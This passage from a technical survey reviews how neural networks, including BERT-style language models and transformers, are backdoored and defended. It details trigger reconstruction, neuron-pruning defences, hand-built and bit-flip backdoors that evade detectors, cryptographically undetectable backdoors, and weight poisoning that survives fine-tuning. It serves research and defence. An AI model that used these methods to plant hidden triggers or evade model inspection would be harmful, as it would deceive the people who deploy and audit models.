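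To address this problem, the confirmation step uses gradient descent to design a patch that strongly excites the candidate neuron, changes the other neurons in its layer as little as possible, and covers at most about 6% of the image. The defender then puts the patch on other clean images and measures how many get the target label. In a network without a backdoor, neurons tend to respond to shared features, so it is hard to excite one without changing others in its layer. A variant of this step reconstructs simple image filters instead of patches.

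Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones, covering six datasets and seven architectures. They had trained 170 of the backdoored networks themselves, and for these the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of images in every combination of dataset, architecture and trigger type. For the three traffic-sign networks from *BadNets*, the success rates were 97% with the yellow square, 77% with the bomb and 98% with the flower, compared with 5% for a clean network.

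Some clean networks also had high scores, up to 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a few of these networks, the reconstructed "trigger" resembled antlers and caused other pictures to be classified as deer. Most deer photographs in the dataset show antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them. Nobody planted this feature, but an attacker could use it much like a trigger.

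The ABS paper reports a detection rate above 90% in most cases, but this number is the average success of the reconstructed triggers, not the share of backdoored networks that a fixed rule would flag. The same table includes Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that reconstructs a trigger for each label without examining inner neurons, and its percentages do count flagged networks. ABS was probably the better method with one image per class, where Neural Cleanse found at most a third of the backdoors that used patches or pixel patterns. The size of the advantage is uncertain, and the paper gives no overall false-alarm rate.

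The team also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository. For one age classifier, a reconstructed patch sent 88% of 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32. For the other 14 age classifiers, the rate ranged from 11% to 57%. The scan could not show whether the outlier was backdoored or just badly trained.

### The one-neuron assumption

ABS works only if raising a single neuron's activation is enough to produce the backdoor behavior. Liu, Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and it held for all the backdoored networks they studied. Depending on the dataset and architecture, they found an average of two to eight neurons per network that could each guide the reconstruction of a working trigger on its own.

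The sweep gives more direct evidence for trojan neurons than the pruning experiments do, because it changes one activation and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. But it does not show that the backdoor needs that neuron. If several neurons can each raise the target label's score, removing one may do little to weaken the backdoor.

The assumption fails if an attacker spreads the backdoor across several neurons that must activate together and have little effect alone. A defender could test groups of neurons, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Liu, Lee and colleagues reconstructed triggers from several compromised neurons at once, and the results looked no better than with one. But they had already found those neurons individually, so the experiment is weak evidence about backdoors whose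 neurons are harmless alone.

The ABS team also tried to evade their own method. They modified training in three ways, either to even out activations within a layer or to keep activations similar with and without the trigger. ABS still found the backdoors, though it had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10. The team stopped strengthening these attacks once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 3%, or earlier if the penalty they were minimising was near zero. A backdoor deliberately designed to rely on several neurons acting together would be a harder test.

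ABS also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. When the team trained triggers that each affected only one class, ABS found nine out of ten, but it also reconstructed a perfect "trigger" for deer in a clean network. An ordinary feature can more easily be mistaken for a trigger when it has to work on fewer images.

### Neurons that break easily

A defender can also disturb the whole network slightly and see what breaks first. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1. The bias is a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted input. With h for the activations of the previous layer, the output of a disturbed neuron is

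output = max(0, (1 + δ) w · h + (1 + ξ) b)

where δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights w and the bias b. Wu and Wang's usual limit was 40% in either direction. Within that limit, gradient descent looks for the changes that cause the most errors on clean images.

Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit on internal disturbance, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target label. The disturbance had activated the backdoor without a trigger.

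A neuron that is silent on clean images can start firing when its weights and bias change. Suppose that on a clean image w · h is 2 and b is −2.2, so the sum is −0.2 and the neuron outputs 0. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48, and the neuron fires. If the neuron is strongly connected to the target label, the network may now give that label to a clean image. An ordinary dormant neuron could also start firing, but it would usually do less damage.

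To decide what to prune, the method gives every neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then adjusts all the masks to minimise

α × (error on clean images) + (1 − α) × (error on clean images under the worst disturbance)

With α at 0.2, the second term dominates, and the masks of fragile neurons shrink. The defender removes every neuron whose mask ends up below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning afterwards. The mask therefore acts as the importance score, and it depends on the rest of the network as well as on the neuron itself.

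This procedure adjusts far fewer numbers than fine-tuning does. ResNet-18, the 18-layer classifier in the main tests, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. They could therefore use just 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Before the defence, six attacks had ASRs of 93% to 100%. Afterwards, five had ASRs below 1% and the sixth had 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by 3.5 points for *BadNets*.

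Removing about 5% of the neurons was typically enough to remove the backdoor in ResNet-18. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang removed two neurons from the second layer and lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.43%, with clean accuracy still at 99.04%. In a later layer, removing 150 neurons lowered the ASR to 4.42% and clean accuracy to 92.48%. The backdoor depended on far more neurons in the later layer, so a count of compromised neurons means little unless it specifies the layer.

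The method assumes that compromised neurons are more fragile than those required for the ordinary task. But networks without backdoors also have fragile neurons, and a harsher search can make the two kinds harder to tell apart. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image, the usual search with one optimisation step left an attack success rate of 0.46%. With ten steps at the same 40% limit, the search removed more neurons but left a success rate of 31%. Wu and Wang think the longer search made too many neurons look suspicious for the method to identify the compromised ones.

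### Abnormal statistics and abnormal weights

The searches described so far require either many test runs or an optimisation. In 2022, one team published two faster methods that treat compromised neurons as statistical outliers within their layer.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, studied the value a neuron computes before its activation function. Across many images, an ordinary neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve, and adding the trigger barely changes them. A compromised neuron's values form two separate bell curves, one for clean images and one for triggered images. A defender can use this difference in two ways, depending on the data available.

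A defender who has the poisoned training set can train the network on it, backdoor included, and then look for neurons with a mixture of two curves. The score is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the density of the neuron's values after rescaling to a variance of 1. Among all distributions with the same variance, a single bell curve has the highest entropy, so a mixture has lower entropy. The defender prunes neurons whose entropy is far below their layer's average.

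A defender who has only the network and some clean images can use batch normalisation instead. Networks with this common component rescale each channel by its mean and variance, and the checkpoint stores averages of both from training. If the training data was poisoned, the stored numbers describe clean and triggered images together. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the stored values μ′ and σ′:

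mismatch = log(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²) / (2σ′²) − ½

For an ordinary neuron, the two pairs nearly agree and the mismatch is close to 0. Suppose a compromised neuron has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and 10% of the training images carried the trigger. The stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is about 1.8, which gives a mismatch of 0.28.

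Zheng and colleagues tested both scores on ResNet-18 against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They pruned neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average. After pruning, ASRs were between 0.6% and 8.9% with the entropy score and between 0.6% and 7.0% with the mismatch score. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both scores reduced the ASRs of six attacks to 1.6% or less. The exception was an attack whose trigger imitates reflections in glass, which still had ASRs of 17% and 24%.

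The mismatch score took 0.39 seconds to compute on 500 images, and for some attacks ten images were enough. But it relies on the network using batch normalisation and on the stored averages including triggered images. The team did not test attacks that modify the weights directly, where those averages might not include any triggered images.

The other approach requires no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, started from the fact that a small trigger has a large effect on a compromised neuron. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the smallest number L for which

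‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

In words, the output can change by at most L times as much as the input. Calculating L exactly for an inner neuron is hard, but multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers up to that neuron gives an upper bound:

L(neuron) ≤ (size of the neuron's own weights) × (stretching factors of all earlier layers)

The second part is the same for every neuron in a layer, so only the first matters for comparing them. In an ordinary layer, the first part is the length of the neuron's weight vector. A neuron with weights 2, −3 and 1 has a Lipschitz score of √(4 + 9 + 1), or about 3.7. The attacker in *Trojaning Attack*, who adds up absolute weights, would give the same neuron a score of 6. The attacker's and defender's rules are therefore similar. For convolutional filters, the team uses an approximate stretching factor that takes batch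 normalisation into account.

The defender prunes every neuron whose score exceeds its layer's mean by more than u standard deviations. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. To check the idea, they measured how much a known trigger changed each channel of a *BadNets* network. Most channels with exceptionally large changes also had exceptionally high scores.

They then compared the method on CIFAR-10 with two of the earlier searches, which had 500 clean images while the Lipschitz method had none.

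| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Lipschitz pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, one target label | 100% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| *BadNets*, each label to the next | 93.9% | 66.8% | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| *Trojaning Attack* | 100% | 86.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 100% | 93.2% | 11.8% | 2.8% |
| Faint blended pattern | 99.6% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
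| Different trigger for each image | 97.9% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

On average, Lipschitz pruning reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. The calculation took about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The method can run without data, but a defender who has no images cannot measure accuracy and so cannot tell whether u was chosen badly. If u is too high, the backdoor survives, and if it is too low, the network loses neurons it needs. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general, but the best value for the VGG-16 architecture was about 9. The method also assumes that a compromised neuron has unusually large weights, which an attacker could try to avoid.

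### Results from one laboratory to the next

These tests do not give a reliable ranking of the methods. Wu and Wang applied Fine-Pruning to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, as did Zheng and colleagues. In Wu and Wang's experiment, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 65% against a blended pattern and 3% against poisoned images with correct labels. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the figures were 3% and 93%. The details of the attacks and the tuning of the defence evidently mattered a great deal. Each team was also comparing its own new method with older ones.

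*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) later benchmarked sixteen ways of removing backdoors in 122,236 experiments. Many gave some protection, but how well they worked varied considerably with the setting. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better overall than two early ones.

Looking inside the network did work against many attacks designed to escape notice elsewhere. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Attacks with nearly invisible triggers, or with inner representations that resembled those of clean images, still produced prominent compromised neurons, and defences that prune or retrain the network could remove them. Xu and colleagues then built an attack that repeatedly prunes the most suspicious neurons during training. This spread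 the backdoor across the network, and it resisted the pruning and fine-tuning defences they tried.

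## Hand-built backdoors and the limits of detection (2021–2025)

From 2018 to 2022, researchers searching for backdoors mostly looked for side effects of training on poisoned data, such as neurons that stay silent on clean images. An attacker who sets the weights directly can better control these side effects by choosing which neurons carry the backdoor and how large each weight is. From 2021, researchers built backdoors this way in image classifiers, and by 2025 they needed to change only one bit. Meanwhile, cryptographers proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test of a certain kind.

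### A chain of neurons from trigger to output

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, started from the fact that a single neuron can compute simple logic. Take a neuron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". A neuron with one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes "not". An attacker could write any trigger condition into an empty network by chaining such neurons.

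A trained network isn't empty, so the attacker has to take over existing neurons without disturbing the ordinary task. Hong and colleagues' attacker has the finished network and 50 to 250 sample images, and may not change the architecture. Most of the work happens in the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before:

1. **Find expendable neurons.** The attacker ablates neurons one at a time and keeps those whose removal costs no accuracy on the samples.
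2. **Separate the activations.** Among these, the attacker picks the neurons that differ most between clean and triggered images, and strengthens their incoming weights until the two ranges of activation barely overlap.
3. **Silence them on clean images.** The attacker lowers each neuron's bias until clean images hardly activate it. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias.
4. **Connect them to the target.** The attacker strengthens the weights from these neurons to the target label's score.

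In the convolutional layers, the attacker replaces a few filters with ones that contain the trigger's pattern, since a filter responds most strongly to a pattern that matches its weights. For deeper networks, Hong and colleagues left the filters unchanged and adjusted the trigger to suit the network.

Zheng and colleagues later searched for this kind of gap between clean and triggered activations. But their scores rely on traces left by training on triggered images, and a hand-built backdoor has no such traces.

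The attack had a success rate of at least 96% on every network that Hong and colleagues edited, and it lowered clean accuracy by about three percentage points at most. Editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for a large face recognition network.

They then tested whether the backdoors survived fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive filters before fine-tuning. The table gives the ASR that remained in small convolutional networks, both for backdoors made by poisoning and for those built by hand. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

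| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned, after fine-tuning | Hand-built, after fine-tuning | Poisoned, after Fine-Pruning | Hand-built, after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 97% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pixels | 97% | 97% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pixels | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
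| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

The hand-built backdoors and most of the poisoned ones survived both defences, so these defences were weak in this setting. The experiment gives only mixed evidence that building a backdoor by hand makes it harder to remove, because Fine-Pruning damaged the hand-built backdoors more than the poisoned ones on CIFAR-10.

Fine-Pruning misses the neurons silenced by the guard bias because it prunes only the last convolutional layer, and those neurons are in the fully connected layers after it. In the convolutional layers, the attacker uses only filters that have survived a trial pruning. The results don't show what would happen if a defender also pruned the fully connected layers.

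Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for each label, relies on triggers being small. On handwritten digits, checkerboard triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels (at least a sixth of the image) reduced its detection rate to 10% or less, while the attack success rate stayed above 98%. An attacker who poisons data could also enlarge the trigger, so this result provides little information about hand-built weights.

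Other tests did separate the two kinds of backdoor. Hong and colleagues searched fully connected networks for patterns that worked as triggers. Patterns recovered from poisoned networks worked 44% to 97% of the time, compared with at most 19% for those from networks with hand-built backdoors. When Hong and colleagues altered images to cause mistakes, the poisoned networks misclassified them as the target label disproportionately often, as in *Trojaning Attack*, but the networks with hand-built backdoors didn't.

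The attacker also kept every new weight below the layer's existing maximum, so a histogram of the layer's weights looked normal. But a histogram can miss a neuron with many moderately large weights. The Lipschitz score from 2022, which covers all of a neuron's weights, might detect it. Hong and colleagues did not report a test against ABS either, although it was already available.

They concluded that no defence can stop every hand-built backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. But they believed that for any particular backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. They compared detecting these backdoors to finding malicious functions in a compiled program, and suggested that trainers instead supply a cryptographic proof that they followed an agreed training procedure.

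### A neuron delivered in program code

A published model usually comes with code that defines its architecture, and an attacker can tamper with that code instead. In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) added seven lines that insert one neuron after the first convolutional layer. They trained only this neuron and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The neuron reads one binary digit from each of 32 numbers in the layer's output, and fires only if all 32 digits match a secret pattern. The digits come from several places after the binary point, so an attacker can set them by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. With a random pattern, the probability of an accidental match is

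(1/2)³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion

Almost any image can carry this trigger, whereas PoTrojan's added neuron, which also required an exact match, responded to only one particular image. Many different pixel changes produce the same 32 digits, so triggered images need not share a visible pattern. The digits also jump between 0 and 1 instead of changing gradually, so a defender trying to reconstruct the trigger by gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

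Liu, Li and colleagues' attack had a 100% success rate on every image network they tried, including transformers that classify images, and did not change accuracy on clean inputs. In a speech recognition network, it changed about 75% of the targeted words. They also report that the backdoor escaped nine detectors.

Anyone who reads the code can easily see the neuron, and it disappears if a user loads the original weights into a trustworthy copy of the program. The attack therefore depends on users not checking. In a survey of 400 people by Liu, Li and colleagues, 55% of security researchers, 45% of machine learning researchers, 22% of practitioners and 19% of students said they would manually inspect the code of a third-party model. These figures are self-reported, so the real shares may be lower.

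### One neuron in each layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor without any images or added parts. Their attacker picks one neuron in every layer except the last and links them into a path. The first neuron on the path acts as a switch. Its output depends only on the pixels in the region where the trigger will go:

switch = max(0, Σₙ wₙxₙ + b)

The attacker computes the trigger from the neuron's weights, making each pixel as bright as possible if its weight is positive and as dark as possible if it is negative. This gives the largest weighted sum any image can produce, and the attacker sets the bias b so that this sum is just enough to activate the neuron.

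Suppose the region has three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the weights are 0.6, −0.9 and 0.5. The trigger is (1, 0, 1), which gives a sum of 1.1. With a bias of −1.0, the switch outputs 0.1. If the first pixel is 0.8 instead of 1, the sum is 0.98 and the switch outputs 0. Each later neuron on the path multiplies the signal, so multiplying by 10 in each of three layers would turn 0.1 into 100. In the last layer, the signal raises the target label's score and lowers the others.

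Cao and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on all datasets and networks, with a loss of less than 3% in clean accuracy. They also report that the backdoor got past six defences and was more resilient to them than Hong and colleagues' attack.

Their formal claims are limited to particular methods. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove that Neural Cleanse cannot detect the backdoor and that fine-tuning techniques cannot remove it. They also claim that MNTD, a detector trained on examples of clean and backdoored networks, cannot detect it. The design makes these results plausible. If no clean image opens the switch, the path adds nothing to any clean prediction, and training on clean images produces no gradient that would change the switch.

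These proofs do not cover every way of inspecting the weights. In the paper's illustration of a convolutional network, each later filter on the path has a single nonzero weight surrounded by zeros, a pattern that ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. The ABS sweep might also detect the path, since raising the activation of a neuron on it pushes the output towards the same label on every image. ABS would then have to reconstruct the trigger by gradient descent, which a closed switch could prevent.

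### One changed bit

In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) made the smallest change so far, flipping one bit (binary digit) in one weight of the last layer while the network was in a computer's memory. The weight connects one neuron to the score of one label. Because computers store weights in a form of scientific notation, flipping one bit can turn 0.75 into 1.5.

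The attacker chooses the weight first and then computes a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding into it, much as in *Trojaning Attack*. In the paper's illustration, the trigger raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10.

| | Activation | Added to the label's score with weight 0.75 | Added with weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Triggered image | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

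The flip hardly affects clean images because the neuron's activation on them is small. The trigger would also add 7.5 without the flip, so in this illustration the attack relies as much on activating the neuron as on changing the weight.

Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6% and an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.06% across four image datasets and several architectures, including a vision transformer. Their models stored each weight in 32 bits. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) reports an average ASR of 98.9% after flipping one bit in quantized models, which store weights less precisely to save memory.

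If the flip happens only in memory, the checkpoint on disk is unchanged, so checking its hash will not detect the change. A defender would have to compare the running copy with the file. As in *Trojaning Attack*, the chosen neuron keeps its original incoming weights, so a search for neurons with abnormal incoming weights would not find it.

### Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

The attacks described so far escaped particular defences, and a better defence might catch them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could defeat every efficient defence, including those not yet invented.

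In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it alter minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get it approved.

The first construction uses a simple checksum. The attacker divides the input's entries into n groups and writes a secret list of n bits into the network. For each group, the network computes whether the number of non-negative entries is odd or even. If all n results match the list, the backdoor determines the network's output. For a randomly chosen list, a given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but an attacker who knows the list can make any input match by changing at most one entry per group. However, anyone who reads the network can also find the list and use the backdoor.

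To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has two keys. The private key produces signatures for messages, and the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and adds a component to the network that checks signatures with the public key.
2. The network treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
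3. If the signature is invalid, the network gives its ordinary answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer specified by one bit of the message.

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets that bit, signs the message with the private key and writes the signature into the input. With w for the rest of the message, y for the answer bit and σ for the signature, the altered network computes

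h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the original network and the two possible answers are 1 and −1.

The two networks can differ only on an input that contains a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient procedure can do. Under this assumption, no practical number of queries can distinguish the altered network from the original. This result, called black-box undetectability, applies to any model.

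The signature also protects the trigger from people who can read the weights. They would see the public key but could not use it to produce a triggered input. Even someone who had collected many triggered inputs could not make a new one. But people who can read the weights could still discover the backdoor, because the construction does not disguise the component that checks signatures.

Fine-tuning may not remove this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent does not change its weights. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that the training had no effect.

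### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

White-box undetectability, a stronger property, means that no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for a much narrower class of models.

Their main case is a network with a single hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. Its output is

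h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, which depends on a secret vector k. For each gᵢ, the product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn, and since

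cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz)

every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

The gᵢ look like ordinary random vectors to someone who doesn't know k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling them apart from ordinary random vectors is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption on the assumption that these problems are hard, even for quantum computers. A second proof, based on a different assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random neurons that use the common max(0, z) activation.

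The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training is therefore not enough unless it also covers where those numbers came from.

This backdoor is less secure than the signature in one respect. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other input.

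### What the theorems mean for transformers

A transformer, too, can pass every practical black-box test and still contain a signature backdoor, provided its inputs have room for a signature. Behavioural testing alone therefore cannot guarantee that an untrusted language model has no backdoor.

The theorem does not show that every backdoor in a language model is this hard to find. A tester can come across a fixed trigger string, such as a lone §, by trying short strings. The theorem is also not evidence that a single neuron can hide a backdoor from testers, because the signature construction requires a circuit that processes many bits of input.

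The white-box proofs do not cover ordinary transformers, because they require a hidden layer that stays random, and training normally adjusts every layer of a transformer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore broader than their proofs about weight inspection.

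The definition also assumes the defender has only the suspect model. A defender with a clean original can find an edit by comparing the two files, whatever cryptography the edit contains.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights. The construction is claimed to prevent a defender who has the weights from eliciting the hidden behaviour. This is a weaker claim than white-box undetectability, since the defender might still detect that a backdoor is present.

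Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot get this kind of protection by poisoning labels alone. If training on labelled examples installs a secret rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about equally well. Poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

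Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
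|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

The result assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggered inputs, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. It covers recovering the rule but not finding the neurons that implement it. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, because they can insert a rule that no training procedure could learn.

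### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when detection is impossible, a defender can try to make any backdoor useless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such method, which runs the network on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs.

Suppose that the network gives a loan application a score of −0.8, and that the backdoor changes the score to 1. If only 1% of the noisy copies still trigger the backdoor, the average is

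0.99 × (−0.8) + 0.01 × 1 = −0.782

and the application is still rejected. This works for any network, however its maker built it, because the averaging smooths out sudden changes between nearby inputs. For the averaged answers to remain accurate, though, the correct answer must itself change smoothly as the input changes.

The noise also has to be much larger than the attacker's change to the input, and more noise makes the network less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Text has no obvious equivalent of slight noise, since replacing a single word can change the correct answer.

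A client can also act earlier by supplying the random numbers for training and requiring a proof that the trainer used them correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training. This approach also helps only if the client can specify the training procedure, and a client who is paying for expertise may not be able to.

In 2025, Goldwasser and other co-authors published further work on removing backdoors without detecting them, an approach called "oblivious defense". Kaneko considers it the natural response when a defender cannot get representative examples of the trigger.

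## Backdoors in pretrained language models (2020–2025)

In most attacks on image classifiers, the victim received a finished network. Attackers faced a different problem with language models, because by 2020 users typically downloaded a general model such as BERT, which Google had pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tuned it on a smaller set of labelled examples. The same checkpoint could end up in spam filters, toxicity detectors and review classifiers.

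An attacker who published a tampered checkpoint could therefore reach many systems at once, but the backdoor had to survive fine-tuning by people who had never seen the trigger. The attacker does not control this fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In *BadNets*, the yellow-square trigger no longer produced a chosen label after the network was retrained on Swedish traffic signs.

### Preparing for someone else's fine-tuning

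In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) looked for pretrained weights with a backdoor that would still work after a user fine-tuned them. They assume the attacker knows the user's task and has either the user's training data or a similar public dataset. The triggers are rare letter pairs such as "cf" and "bb".

The attacker wants weights that make the backdoor as reliable as possible after fine-tuning. Measuring this directly would require a full fine-tuning run for every small change to the weights, so Kurita and colleagues looked only one fine-tuning step ahead. They compared the gradients of two errors, the backdoor error on triggered text and the task error on ordinary text. An error's gradient lists how fast the error would rise if each weight increased. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of the task error. This step also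 lowers the backdoor error if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, but weakens the backdoor if it is negative. The attacker therefore trains the model to minimise the backdoor error plus a penalty for a negative dot product.

Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of its backdoor error is (2, −1). If the gradient of the task error is (1, 1), the dot product is 1, so fine-tuning also reduces the backdoor error. If the task gradient is (−1, 1), the dot product is −3, so fine-tuning increases the backdoor error and the penalty applies.

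The second part of the method replaces the trigger's embedding, the vector that initially represents it in the model. The attacker picks ten words that strongly indicate the target label, such as "great" for positive reviews, averages their embeddings from a clean fine-tuned model, and uses the result as the trigger's new embedding. The user's fine-tuning hardly changes this embedding because the trigger almost never appears in the user's data.

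With both parts, the attack made BERT label every triggered negative review as positive, whichever of four datasets the attacker had used. Clean accuracy was 92.2% to 92.4%, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. Plain poisoning, without the penalty or the new embedding, also reached 100% ASR with three of the four datasets. The methods differed more when the user fine-tuned with a higher learning rate (larger training steps) and smaller batches. The table gives the ASR in that harder test. An untampered model labeled 6.3% of the triggered negative reviews as positive in the same test.

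| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | Penalty only | New embedding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own dataset | 39.5% | 50.5% | 38.6% | 63.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 10.3% | 29.6% | 30.1% | 52.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.5% | 14.3% | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7% | 10.3% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

The penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning on two of the datasets, so it was useful mainly in combination with the new embedding. Larger training steps may be a partial defence, since they removed much of the backdoor in the harder test, but they also lowered the untampered model's accuracy by two percentage points.

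Results on other tasks varied. In toxicity detection, the full attack made at least 96.7% of toxic comments pass as harmless under the usual settings. It was less effective on spam, probably because spam emails contain many other signs of being spam. With the user's own data, the full attack got 57.8% of spam past the filter and barely affected the filter's ordinary performance. Plain poisoning got 97.1% through but damaged the filter so badly that a user would have noticed.

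Kurita and colleagues also propose a way to find such triggers. A defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into sample texts, records how often it flips the label, and compares this with how common the word is. In the review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words that flipped the label unusually often. They were harder to spot in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. The test assumes the trigger is a single word.

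### Triggers that fit the surrounding text

A stray "cf" also looks odd to a human reader. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, used combinations of ordinary words instead. Their attack, TrojanLM, might respond when "Alice" and "Bob" appear in the same passage, but not when only one of them does. A text generator based on GPT-2 writes a sentence that contains both words and fits the sentence next to it. After a remark about a popular Netflix series, it produced "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series."

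A model trained only on sentences with both trigger words often responded to either word alone. In one test, a toxicity classifier built on BERT correctly labelled only 57% of comments that contained one of the two words. Adding correctly labelled examples with only one of the words to the training data raised this to 94%.

In toxicity detection, TrojanLM had an attack success rate (ASR) of 86% to 99%. Fine-tuning the whole model, instead of only the classifier on top of it, lowered the ASR by less than five percentage points. In question answering, an attack counted as successful if the system took its answer from the inserted sentence, and the ASR was 79% to 97%.

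### NeuBA and the output vector

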